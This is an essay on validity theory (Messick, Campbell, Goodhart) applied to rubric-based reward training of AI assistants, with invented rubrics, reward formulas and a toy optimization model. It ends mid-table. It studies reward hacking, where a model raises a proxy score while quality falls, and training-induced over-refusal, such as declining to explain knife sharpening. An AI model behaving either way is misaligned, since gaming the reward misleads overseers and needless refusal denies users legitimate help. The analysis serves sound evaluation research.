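# What happens to measures of AI values when models are trained on them: consequential validity and Campbell's law

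## From a value to a score, and from a score to a training target

Companies that build AI assistants write down how they want the assistants to behave. They might write, for example, that an assistant should not help people hurt others. Developers cannot directly measure how well a model meets that standard, so they score something they can observe, such as whether the model refuses when a user asks for help with an assault, and treat the score as evidence of how well it meets the standard overall. Developers also train models to raise such scores, and this training can change what the scores mean.

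Two older ideas deal with such changes. Samuel Messick, a theorist of educational and psychological testing, held that the effects of using a score are part of the evidence about its validity, a claim usually called consequential validity. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that an indicator deteriorates as decisions come to depend on it, a claim now known as Campbell's law. Both were thinking of people and institutions, and how far their ideas apply to language models is partly an empirical question.

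### From the sentence to a rubric

The sentence about hurting others is vague. "Hurt" could cover a broken arm or a cruel remark, and "help" could mean a set of instructions, a word of encouragement, or a crime novel that includes too much accurate chemistry. Before measuring anything, someone has to choose which quality to measure. That quality is the construct, which can't be observed directly. Here the construct is harmlessness in a fairly narrow sense: a harmless assistant does not contribute to serious physical harm to other people, and it still helps with everything else. Without the second condition, a model that answered nothing would count as perfectly harmless.

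AI evaluators often measure a concept without first defining it explicitly, as Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position*. Wallach and colleagues borrow a framework from the social sciences that separates a broad idea, the explicit definition someone adopts for it, and the procedures that produce numbers. Two well-known benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only loosely, so the crowdworkers who helped make them had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation still counts.

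An indicator is something observable that is scored as a sign of the construct. In Wallach and colleagues' example, the construct is text that demeans social groups, and the indicators are counts of particular turns of phrase, such as equating a group with an animal. The measurement is the sum of those counts. If the list of phrases left out common slurs, the measurement would miss them too, however carefully the annotators counted. For harmlessness, a developer might check whether a reply withholds dangerous steps, points the user towards help, and avoids abuse. A reader can check all of these from the text of the reply, but a reply could pass every check and still do harm.

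A rubric turns the indicators into a list of weighted criteria against which someone scores a response. Here is an invented one for a request for help with an assault:

- +5: the reply declines to give the harmful steps
- +2: the reply names a source of help
- −3: the reply insults the user

The minus sign marks behaviour to avoid. Rubrics used in practice are longer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a refusal rubric that OpenAI researchers built from yes-or-no statements: the reply contains a short apology, the reply states that it cannot comply, and the reply judges the user.

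A judge, which some papers call a verifier, then decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The judge can be a person, but in training it is usually another language model, because training needs far more verdicts than people could supply. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents (models that act through software tools) to behave safely, checks most of its criteria with ordinary programs and uses a judge model only to decide whether the reply amounts to a refusal.

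A rubric score depends on the judge as well as the criteria, and weaker judges make more mistakes. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on statements they had labelled by hand. Average accuracy ranged from about 44% for the smallest to about 94% for the largest. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 83% of criteria, and in 10% of cases it credited a criterion that the majority rejected. The larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

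### From verdicts to a reward

A reward is the single number that training tries to raise, so the judge's verdicts have to be combined. Mahmoud and colleagues add the weights of the desired criteria that the reply meets to the absolute weights of the undesired criteria that it avoids, and divide by the sum of all the absolute weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

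Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's whole answer to the request for help with an assault is "I can't help with that." It earns 5 for declining and 3 for not insulting the user. It names no source of help, so it earns nothing for that criterion. The reward is (5+3)/10 = 0.8.

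Gunjal and colleagues get the same 0.8 by a slightly different route, since they word each pitfall positively ("the response avoids…") and then take a plain weighted average. The arithmetic does vary between papers, though. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives as the standard choice a formula that subtracts the penalties, divides by the positive weights alone and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. The bare refusal then gets 5/7, or 0.71. Applied to a few other replies, the two formulas give:

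| Reply to the request for help with an assault | Divided by all absolute weights | Divided by positive weights, then clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Declines and names a source of help | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Declines, nothing more | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Declines and insults the user | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Gives the steps politely and adds a helpline number | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Gives the steps politely, nothing more | 0.3 | 0 |

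The replies are in the same order in both columns, with the same tie. A rude refusal earns the same reward as courteous instructions for an assault, with a helpline number at the bottom. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that criteria in a weighted sum compensate for one another, so a reply that fails the most important criterion can recover some of the lost reward by meeting easier ones. A developer could break this tie by raising the first weight from 5 to 50, but the easier criteria would still offset part of the loss, though a smaller part.

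### What the reward does to the model

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) and drawing from those probabilities. The model's parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, determine the probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters by having the model produce text and scoring it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and training adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

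Gunjal and colleagues, for example, sampled 16 replies to each prompt and had GPT-4o-mini judge them. Suppose the 16 replies to the request for help with an assault were ten bare refusals scored 0.8, two refusals with a source of help, such as a helpline number, scored 1.0, and four polite sets of instructions scored 0.3. The average is 0.7. Their training algorithm compares each reply with the rest of its group, so it makes both kinds of refusal more likely, especially the fuller one, and the instructions less likely. After many rounds, the instructions become rare and the average climbs to around 0.8. Training then does little to reinforce a bare refusal, but it still reinforces a refusal with a source of help.

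In this imagined run, the training does roughly what the developer hoped. But the update uses only the reward, so the sentence about not helping people hurt others and the thinking behind the definition of harmlessness can affect the model only by changing it.

If a user asks a harmless question, such as how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and the model again writes "I can't help with that," the same rubric still gives the reply (5+3)/10 = 0.8. The reply earns 5 points for declining and 3 for insulting nobody, but none for naming a source of help. A useful answer about whetstones scores only 0.3 from a judge that applies the rubric literally, because it doesn't decline anything and so misses the 5 points.

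The judge's scores are debatable. Perhaps a reply cannot decline harmful steps when the question called for none, in which case the refusal drops to 0.3 as well. Or perhaps any reply free of harmful steps should pass, in which case both get 0.8. The useful answer doesn't score higher than the refusal on any of these readings. If training included knife questions alongside assault questions, the literal reading would push the model towards over-refusal, which means declining requests it could have answered safely, and the other two readings would do nothing to prevent it.

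Developers know about this problem, and Mu and colleagues designed their rules to address it. When the model should refuse a request, the best reply is a short apology and a statement of inability. When a request is permitted, such as classifying hateful text without writing more of it, the rules rank compliance first and refusal lower. *RUBAS* likewise varies the weights by type of request and can switch off a whole group of criteria by setting its weight to zero. *Rubrics as Rewards* goes further and uses a separate rubric for every prompt. All of these approaches need a person or a classifier to sort harmful requests from harmless ones before the rubric applies, and that sorting is a large part of what harmlessness originally meant.

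### One score, two uses

The rubric's scores are calculated the same way however people use them. In practice, people use the same score in two quite different ways.

Evaluators may want to use a rubric to describe a model that was not trained on it. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, adds up weighted criteria to give a total meant to help describe how a model reasons. The weights range from −3 to +3, with −3 for errors that make a response actively harmful or ruin its reasoning.

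A score becomes a training target when someone trains a model to raise it. A benchmark built for assessment can easily be put to this use. HealthBench, for example, is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics for assessing models. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of the conversations and set aside 1,000 others for testing. This split sensibly keeps the test questions out of the training data. It protects less against habits that score well on this style of rubric in general, because those habits would earn points on the test questions too.

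Training on a rubric can change what its scores tell us, as the helpline number shows. Among models that weren't trained on the invented rubric, a reply that includes the number is probably careful in other ways too, because whatever training led the model to suggest help likely also made it cautious about the request. Once training adds 0.2 to the reward for including the number, it appears in nearly every reply, careful or careless, and no longer helps distinguish them. Wallach and colleagues insist that evidence for a measure's validity in one context does not settle its validity in another, so evaluators have to check again. They are writing about evaluation, but turning a score into a reward also seems to be a very large change of context.

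Campbell saw the same problem in public administration. *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979), reprinted from a December 1976 Dartmouth College occasional paper, states his law. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. Campbell thought an achievement test could be a good sign of what pupils know after ordinary teaching, but that it stops being one when the score becomes the goal of the teaching.

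Both halves of Campbell's law have a counterpart in the invented rubric. The indicator is damaged because the helpline number stops being informative, and the behavior it was meant to track is damaged because the model starts to refuse questions about kitchen knives. The parallel is limited, though, because Campbell described people who distort a number when their jobs and budgets are at stake, while a training algorithm has no stake and simply makes high-scoring text more likely. Campbell also put his law forward tentatively, "at least for the U.S. scene" and on evidence he called mostly anecdotal. It is better treated as a hypothesis about models than as a finding about them.

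*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) distinguishes two threats to a score's validity, both of which can be present before anyone trains on the score. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out important parts of the construct. The invented rubric has no criterion about encouragement, so a reply that withholds the steps but encourages the user still gets 0.8. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the score changes for reasons unrelated to the construct. Adding a helpline number that doesn't work where the user lives raises a refusal's score from 0.8 to 1.0 without protecting anyone. Mu and colleagues had a similar problem when some of their annotators, ranking replies about self-harm, preferred those with a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people in other countries.

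Messick thought that both threats are present in every assessment. If so, a flaw in a rubric is not by itself a reason to discard the score, since every score would then have to be discarded. The decision should depend on how much harm the flaw does, which can increase during training.

The score rises whether the model improves or merely learns what the judge rewards, so the score alone can't distinguish the two. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat the training score as a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality wanted, and also use judges that play no part in training. A panel of stronger models applies the same rubric to the same replies to catch the training judge's mistakes. This check can't catch what the rubric leaves out, so they also have strong judges assess the replies without a rubric. If the proxy reward rises while the quality wanted stays flat or falls, the model is reward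 hacking. The outside judges are also models that make errors, and Mahmoud and colleagues decline to call the panel ground truth. A rubric score can thus measure behaviour well one month and badly the next, even if the rubric hasn't changed.

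## Do the effects of using a score bear on its validity?

If a rubric can measure harmlessness well one month and badly the next without anyone editing it, its validity must depend on more than the rubric itself. Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American maker of standardised tests, took a similar view of examinations. In his theory, validity is a property of how people interpret scores and act on them. A score depends on the questions, the people answering them and the circumstances, so its meaning can change when any of these changes. He therefore described validation, the gathering of evidence about validity, as a continuing process.

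He used the word "score" broadly, for any summary of consistent behaviour or features, and his examples include the quality of artistic products and school dropout rates. A rubric total for a language model's replies fits that definition. But he worked out the details with human test-takers in mind, and some of them have to be reversed before they apply to a model.

### One kind of validity with six aspects

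The American testing standards of 1954 recognised four types of validity, which a 1966 revision cut to three. Content validity was for tests of what pupils had learned, criterion-related validity for tests that predicted something else, such as success in a job, and construct validity for tests of unseen traits such as anxiety. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, describes how crude the criterion-related approach could get. In 1946 the psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. On that view the invented harmlessness rubric would be a valid test of politeness, since rude replies lose points.

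Messick objected that people treated the three types as substitutes, as if evidence of one kind could stand in for the rest. He folded them all into construct validity and then distinguished six aspects of it, which work as a list of things to check. Applied to the harmlessness rubric, they look like this:

| Aspect | What it concerns | A question about the harmlessness rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks are relevant and cover the important parts of the construct | Do the prompts include harmless questions that sound dangerous? |
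| Substantive | Whether test-takers really use the abilities in question | Does the model decline because a request is dangerous, or because it contains the word "knife"? |
| Structural | Whether the scoring combines the parts sensibly | Should a helpline number make up for dangerous instructions? |
| Generalizability | Whether the score's meaning holds across tasks, groups, occasions and raters | Would the score be similar in another language, or with another judge? |
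| External | Whether the score relates to other measures as theory predicts | Do experts who read the replies agree with the score, and does it differ from a score for politeness? |
| Consequential | What the score implies about value, and what happens when people use it | What happens to users, and to the model, when a developer acts on the score? |

Messick thought the most illuminating evidence might come from studying how people arrive at their answers, for instance by asking them to think aloud. The obvious counterpart for a model is to read its written reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

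He also arranged the theory in a table of four cells. The columns separate interpreting a score from using it, and the rows separate two sources of justification:

| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Construct validity | Construct validity, plus relevance and utility |
| Consequences | Construct validity, plus value implications | Everything in the other cells, plus social consequences |

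For the harmlessness rubric, the top left cell covers whether a high total indicates a harmless model. The top right adds whether the total helps with a particular decision, such as which model to release, and whether it helps enough to justify using it. The bottom left covers what the total's name implies. A developer who calls it "harmlessness" suggests that a high number is good and invites people to act on it, which they might not do if it were called "refusal style". The bottom right adds the effects of people acting on the total.

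Messick put construct validity in every cell of the table because he didn't want anyone to separate the parts. He admitted that the distinctions were fuzzy, since interpreting a score is already a way of using it and consequences are a form of evidence. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends most of his theory but calls the table a mistake because its rows and columns encouraged readers to separate what he wanted to join. The usual name for his idea, "consequential validity", also encourages this separation, though Messick explicitly warned against treating it as a separate type of validity. He thought the effects of using a score belonged within construct validity because they can help show what the score means.

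### Which effects count against a score

Messick thought a bad effect of using a score counts against its validity only if it results from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance, the two flaws in the invented rubric described earlier. He considered the bad effects of an accurate score a problem of social policy.

Suppose a developer trains a new model on the invented rubric and also uses the rubric to decide which older models to keep on sale. Three things go wrong:

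- The new model refuses to explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife. The definition of harmlessness covers such help but the rubric does not, so the effect comes from underrepresentation.
- A user in Portugal rings the American helpline number in a reply and can't get through. The rubric rewarded the number anyway, so the effect comes from irrelevant variance.
- The developer withdraws an older model that readily explains how to injure people, and some small firms lose a cheap tool for translating invoices. The low score was correct. Whether the added safety is worth the firms' loss is a question of policy, and no change to the rubric would answer it.

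Whether a bad effect counts against a score's validity or is a policy problem depends on how the developer defined the construct. If the developer had defined harmlessness only as never contributing to injury, the model that refuses the knife question would count as harmless, and its refusal would be a policy problem. Messick knew that the boundary of a construct was contentious. He noted that skill in explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader quality that American mathematics teachers called mathematical power. A developer therefore has to fix the definition before looking at the effects. Otherwise the developer could reclassify any embarrassing effect as a policy problem by narrowing the definition.

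The attribution test also requires a causal judgement, which can be hard to make. The model might refuse the knife question because of the gap in the rubric, because its training prompts included hardly any harmless questions, or because it was already over-cautious. AI developers can investigate the cause more easily than schools, which can't put the same pupils through the same year twice. Developers can add a criterion for useful answers, train again from the same starting model on the same prompts, and compare the results. If the refusals largely disappear, the gap was at least part of the cause.

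### Scores that are too high

When Messick discusses bad consequences, he worries mostly about scores that are too low. For example, a pupil who knows the science but reads slowly may do badly on a science test with long questions. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty. It was a natural worry for someone whose tests helped decide who got a job or a place at college.

The opposite flaw, construct-irrelevant easiness, fits trained models better. It occurs when something unrelated to the construct makes a task easier for some test-takers, so their scores are invalidly high. Messick's examples are a comprehension passage that some readers already know well and a sight-reading test that uses a piece some musicians have already practised. A model trained on a rubric is rather like a musician who has practised the test piece thousands of times and received a mark after every attempt.

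For example, if a model adds the useless helpline number to one in five polite refusals before training and to all of them afterwards, the average score of its refusals rises from 0.84 to 1.0.

The word "variance" can mislead in this example, because the number appears in all of the trained model's refusals. An evaluator who looked only at those refusals would find nothing odd. The distortion shows up when someone compares the model with an earlier version or with one trained differently.

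Messick's concern about underrepresentation also has to be reversed. He feared that a test might leave out something that would have let people show their competence, but with a trained model the greater danger is that the rubric leaves out something that would have exposed a fault. Nobody involved has much reason to complain about this, either. Some job applicants have gone to court over unfairly low scores, but a developer is likely to be pleased with an unfairly high one, and the users who get the bad replies may never see the score.

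In a 1996 paper on language testing, Messick discussed washback, the effect of a test on teaching and learning. For example, teachers might replace conversation practice with grammar drills because the examination consists of multiple-choice grammar questions. He counted washback as evidence about validity only where someone could trace it to the test, since teaching can be good or bad for other reasons. He advised reducing underrepresentation and irrelevant difficulty when designing the test, as the most likely way to produce good washback.

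Training on a rubric is unusually direct washback. A teacher who thinks an exam is silly can still teach the rest of the subject, but the training algorithm uses only the reward. Messick's caution about tracing effects to a test still applies, because the choice of prompts and the starting model also shape what the trained model does.

### The case for keeping effects out

Critics of this theory mostly agree that effects matter and that someone should study them, but they deny that the effects are part of validity. In a 1997 exchange, W. James Popham called consequential validity the right concern but the wrong concept. William Mehrens, in the same exchange, gave an example that Cizek repeats with approval in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*. A man has a high reading for PSA, a protein that doctors measure in the blood as a possible sign of prostate cancer. Whether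 the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from whether the treatment that follows helps him, so a botched operation would not make the blood test wrong.

Cizek accepts much of the modern theory, including that validity concerns interpretations of scores and comes in degrees, and that validation involves value judgements and has to continue over time. Unlike Messick, he separates what a score means from whether anyone should use it. A school might require pupils to pass an end-of-course biology test to get a diploma. Strong evidence that the questions match the syllabus supports the claim that the test measures knowledge of biology, but it doesn't show that the school should withhold diplomas from those who fail. If the requirement led more pupils to stay in school, that would be a benefit, but it wouldn't be evidence that the questions match the syllabus. Evidence about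 what a score means can't make up for a lack of evidence about whether to use it, or vice versa, so Cizek thinks that a single overall judgement is impossible, and he adds that nobody has ever produced one.

Cizek does accept that, in rare cases, what happens after testing can reveal something about what the scores mean. One such case is an experiment that the psychologist Robert Guion described, in which men and women packed golf balls from an assembly line. The line was so close to the workers that the men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to move quickly. Their higher failure rate revealed that arm length was affecting a measure of packing speed.

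Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden made a more radical objection in *The concept of validity* (2004). They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it change the reading. On this definition, validity is a fact about the test that doesn't depend on how people use the results or on whether anyone has evidence of it.

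Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, defend the separation by distinguishing what is true, how well the evidence supports it, and what people ought to do. They argue that good measurement can't excuse a wicked use, and that an intelligence test doesn't become more accurate because its use has benefited society. They fear that if "validity" has to cover all three, people will lose sight of the basic question of whether the test measures anything. This is a real danger for a rubric, because a company could point to the good its safety scores have done, such as reducing public complaints, and never show that the scores track harmlessness.

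### The replies

In an example from Shepard's 1993 article, meaning and use are harder to separate than in the biology test. Some American schools used readiness tests to decide which children should start kindergarten and which should wait a year. She argues that justifying this use requires evidence both that scores correlate with later school performance and that low-scoring children who wait do better than they would have without waiting. The comparative studies found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm.

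The schools took a low score to mean, in part, that the child would benefit from waiting a year. If the benefit doesn't appear, that interpretation is false, even if, as Cizek could say, the test measures readiness well and the extra year is just a bad remedy.

Michael Kane's argument-based approach turns this into a general method. People who propose an interpretation or use of a score set out the claims and assumptions that connect the score to their conclusion, then gather evidence on each. Shepard describes Kane's example of an algebra test that places college students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the algebra it requires, and that the remedial course teaches that algebra. Less obviously, it also assumes that students with high scores would not do better in calculus if they took the remedial course too.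 If they would, the college has no reason to separate the two groups, however accurate the test. Messick approved of the method but pointed out that the example ignored how the score was put together. If the score is a simple total, good work on some algebra skills can hide the lack of others, just as a helpline number offsets dangerous instructions in the invented rubric.

Kane's approach also answers the complaint that the theory is too large to apply, since it directs effort to the claims that matter most. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* argues that more ambitious claims need more support and that evaluating a use requires evaluating its consequences. "This reply declines the request and contains a phone number" is a modest claim that may remain true after any amount of training. "This model is harmless" is far more ambitious, and training undermines it much more.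 A developer could write out this kind of validity argument for a rubric before training on it.

Robert Linn replied in the 1997 exchange that test-makers would give effects a low priority if validation left them out. Shepard thinks it is too late to narrow the meaning of "validity", because courts and the public already take it to mean "adequate for its purpose". In 1971, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against an electric company that selected workers with an intelligence test. The test disproportionately excluded black workers, and the company had no evidence that it related to the work. Evidence that the test measured intelligence would not have been enough. The testing profession's official standards, last revised in 2014, likewise define validity as support for interpretations of scores for proposed uses. Shepard concedes, though, that agreement among experts doesn't make a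 definition right.

Official endorsement has not produced much research. NCME's *where my social justice warriors at* (2019), an essay from the American professional body for educational measurement, reports a literature search that found only 16 studies since 1999 that addressed social consequences. The shortage could support Linn, because test-makers neglect effects even when the standards mention them, or Cizek, because an idea that so few people can put into practice may be a bad one.

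Some of the disagreement is about what "validity" means. *Whose consensus is it anyway?* points out that it can mean either that a test measures what it purports to measure, which is a factual claim, or that an interpretation of a score is justifiable, which is an evaluative one. Training models on a test can undermine the factual claim as well as the evaluative one.

### What changes when the score is a training target

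Mehrens's blood test works as an example because the treatment acts on the cancer. Suppose a clinic responded to high readings with a drug that lowered PSA but did nothing to the tumour. The first reading would be no less accurate, but the second would be misleading, and a doctor could not interpret it without knowing how the clinic had responded to the first. Training a model on a rubric similarly risks raising its score without changing the values the rubric is meant to measure.

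Training models on a test can make it invalid even under Borsboom's causal definition. Suppose that, among models not trained on the rubric, those that give out dangerous steps when asked in an unusual way also tend to do so when asked plainly. A test made of plain requests will detect differences in harmlessness, because those differences affect the replies. Developers then train all the models on plain requests until every reply is a polite refusal with a helpline number. Every model now scores 1.0, including some that still give out the steps when a user phrases the request as a scene in a play. The rubric and questions are unchanged, but the test is no longer valid for these models because differences in harmlessness no longer produce differences in the score.

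The argument requires only that validity depends on what causes the scores and that training changes the model producing the replies, so it does not depend on Messick's theory. Judging whether a score is valid after training therefore requires finding out what the training did. Cizek already grants this principle in his exception for the golf-ball packers. He expected such cases to be rare because using a test's results does not usually change what the test measures. Whenever developers train a model on a score, however, they may change what that score measures.

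The argument is weaker when training only loosens the connection between the attribute and the score. The causal definition requires only that differences in the attribute make some difference to the score. On the invented rubric, polite instructions for an assault still get 0.3 and a bare refusal gets 0.8, so harmlessness still affects the score even if most of a recent rise came from helpline numbers. Shepard objects to the definition on these grounds, arguing that most people would doubt an intelligence test if scores depended on intelligence and also on a chance to practise similar questions beforehand. She concludes that the definition works only if the attribute accounts for all of the variation in scores.

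That conclusion seems too strong. Borsboom and colleagues say, in a passage that Shepard herself quotes, that a claim of validity is not a claim that a test is free of bias, so they can accept that practice also affects the scores. But a developer then learns very little from being told that a test is valid. A developer needs to know how much of a rise in scores came from better behaviour and how much from practice, and on the causal definition that is mostly a question about something other than validity, such as bias or overall quality.

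The critics can accept the whole argument and keep their main position. They can treat the trained model as a new test-taker and ask again whether the test is valid for it. The effects of training on the model then matter as a cause and as evidence, but harm to users still has no part in the definition of validity. This reply seems right, and it limits what the argument can show. Under any of these definitions, an effect bears on validity only if it changes the connection between the construct and the score. The harm to the firms that lost their translation tool doesn't do this, and Messick's attribution test excludes it too.

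So the two sides are closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagree about cases like the kindergarten test, whose use Shepard would call invalid and Cizek unjustified. A developer could face the same disagreement over a rubric that measured harmlessness well if training on it brought users no benefit.

The causal definition and Messick's theory also differ on whether the attribute has to exist. Borsboom and Wijsen admit that many educational tests measure a mixture in which it is hard to identify a single attribute. Harmlessness may well be such a mixture. Refusing to help with an assault, recognising that a question about knives is harmless and noticing danger in an unfamiliar phrasing could be separate habits, and training could strengthen one while weakening another. If no single attribute underlies them, every overall harmlessness score is invalid from the start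 under the causal definition, and a developer has to measure the habits separately. Messick's theory applies to any interpretation of a score, so a developer can keep the overall score as long as the evidence supports the developer's interpretation of it.

### How AI researchers have used the theory

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought much of this theory into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argued that many computer systems infer things nobody can observe directly, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending or a teacher's effectiveness. Some of the harms people call unfair, they argued, come from a mismatch between the construct and its measure. Like Messick, they treated consequential validity as part of construct validity, and they used the term to cover how using the measurements affects society. In 2025, Wallach and colleagues extended the approach from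 systems that score people to the evaluation of generative models.

When a score describes a model instead of a person, its consequences fall on different people. A defendant may go to prison because of a court's risk score, but if a model's harmlessness score is wrong, users and the people around them suffer. The score can also lead developers to change the model. *Consequences Validity Evidence* (2025), which compares educational assessment with clinical testing, treats any assessment as an intervention whose effects, intended or not, are evidence about validity. This view needs some defence in schools, because a test can in principle leave pupils much as they were. It is easier to defend when a score is a training target, because the score then both describes the model and determines how training will change it.

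Work from 2026 on training with rubrics studies these effects in terms of proxy rewards and reward hacking, but several of its concerns match Messick's. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, objects to weighted sums because of the same structural problem that Messick found in the algebra test. The outside checks that Mahmoud and colleagues use correspond roughly to Messick's two threats. If the panel disagrees with the training judge, the likely cause is irrelevant variance. If the panel's scores rise but the judges without a rubric see no improvement, the rubric probably omits something important or rewards something that doesn't matter. Both checks come after at least some training, so they can show that a score has lost its meaning but cannot predict how much training that will take.

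## Formal models of how a valid indicator fails under optimization

A formal model can show which scores are at risk before training begins, if its assumptions hold. The model below is an invented example, small enough to work through by hand.

### Nine units of effort

Suppose a user writes that he wants to hurt his neighbour after a long quarrel about a fence. A good reply talks him out of violence and helps him settle the quarrel. The developer's rubric rewards the first but not the second. It also rewards safety warnings, which here help neither the user nor the neighbour.

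Each reply has a budget of effort, $B$, which can stand for its length in hundreds of words. The model spends $x$ on dissuasion, $y$ on the quarrel and $z$ on warnings. The quality of the reply, $V$, and its score, $R$, are

$$V=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y} \qquad\qquad R=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{z}$$

The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first hundred words of dissuasion do more good than the ninth.

Before training, the model writes no warnings and divides its effort evenly, so $x=y=B/2$ and $z=0$. Its replies differ only in $B$. Quality is $2\sqrt{B/2}$ and the score is $\sqrt{B/2}$, which is half the quality in every reply. An evaluator who compared the two across many replies would find a perfect correlation.

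Now suppose $B$ is fixed at 9, perhaps because the developer caps replies at 900 words, and the model is trained until its score is as high as possible. Words about the quarrel don't raise the score, so $y$ drops to zero. Because of the diminishing returns, the score is highest when the model splits the 900 words equally between dissuasion and warnings.

| | Dissuasion ($x$) | Quarrel ($y$) | Warnings ($z$) | Quality ($V$) | Score ($R$) |
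|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 2.12 |
| Trained on the score | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.12 | 4.24 |

The model devotes as much effort to dissuasion as before, but it now gives only warnings and no help with the quarrel. This doubles the score and halves the quality.

The rubric suffers from both of Messick's threats, and their effects can be calculated separately. With construct underrepresentation alone, the rubric would ignore the quarrel but give no credit for warnings. The model would then put all nine units into dissuasion, and quality would be 3.00. With construct-irrelevant variance alone, the rubric would reward help with the quarrel but also reward warnings. The model would then divide the units equally among dissuasion, help with the quarrel and warnings, and quality would be 3.46.

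Separately, the two flaws lower quality by 1.24 and 0.78, a total of 2.02, but together they lower it by 2.12. The combined loss is larger because half of the effort in the trained reply goes to warnings, whereas with underrepresentation alone it would at least have gone to more dissuasion. Underrepresentation does more harm here only because of the weights. If the rubric rewarded all three activities but gave warnings double credit, quality would fall to 2.45 even though no activity was missing from the score.

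### Why the correlation gave no warning

In the untrained replies, $y$ always equals $x$ and $z$ is always zero. Because dissuasion and help with the quarrel rise and fall together, and warnings never appear, the data cannot show which of the first two the rubric rewards or how it scores warnings. Even a score of $2\sqrt{x}-\sqrt{y}$, which penalizes help with the quarrel, would correlate perfectly with quality in these replies.

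A larger sample of the same kind of reply would not help. The evaluator would need replies that break the pattern, such as a short dissuasion followed by a page of warnings, and the untrained model doesn't write them. Real replies vary more than this, but if only one in a thousand contains a page of warnings, those replies barely affect the correlation, however generously the rubric scores them.

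The halving of quality depends on some strong assumptions. One is that the budget is fixed; if training also made replies longer, the trained model would regain its original quality at $B=36$, with four times the effort. Another is that the untrained model already makes the best possible use of its 900 words, so any change can only make the reply worse. The calculation also assumes that the activities compete. If talking about the fence calmed the user down, a rubric that rewarded dissuasion would also encourage talking about the fence. Finally, it assumes that training reaches the highest possible score, but in practice a developer may stop well short of it.

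### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a failure of this kind in monetary policy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short account reposted on a blog, he recalls that central banks began targeting a measure of the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each country chose the measure whose relationship with national income had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was especially bad for the measure the bank had chosen.

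At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a joke and based it on limited observation, not a deeper theory. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Goodhart's law is about the measure, and Campbell's law adds that the process being measured also gets worse. Both happen in the fence example, but the first can happen without the second. Suppose training had left the original 900 words alone and added 450 words of warnings. Quality would stay at 4.24 while the score rose from 2.12 to 4.24. The score would no longer mean what it did, as Goodhart's law predicts, but the user would get the same help as before, with more to read.

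Campbell's law also attributes the failure to pressure on people, whereas Goodhart's sentence gives no cause, so it applies more easily to a training algorithm. Goodhart does mention, however, that officials who have set a target want to show they have met it, and may be tempted to tolerate manipulation that lets them claim success. A developer who has announced a target for a safety score is in a similar position.

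Goodhart later helped supply some of the missing theory. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a prediction rule that is fitted to honest data before the people it will assess start altering their inputs, at some cost to themselves. For certain kinds of cost, they find a rule that manipulation cannot spoil. They work out how people would respond to each candidate rule, then judge the rule on the altered inputs. In the fence example, a developer using this method would test the rubric on replies full of warnings before the model had written any, although it would be difficult to think of warnings beforehand.

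### Four variants, and how they relate to validity

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. A metric can fit its goal badly, and people can then exploit the mismatch. Messick's two threats to validity both describe the mismatch. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), an earlier and widely used classification, also covers what happens when the metric is optimized. It describes four ways optimization can break the statistical relationship between a measure and a goal, only some of which correspond to a validity threat.

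| Variant | How the relationship breaks | Corresponding validity threat |
|---|---|---|
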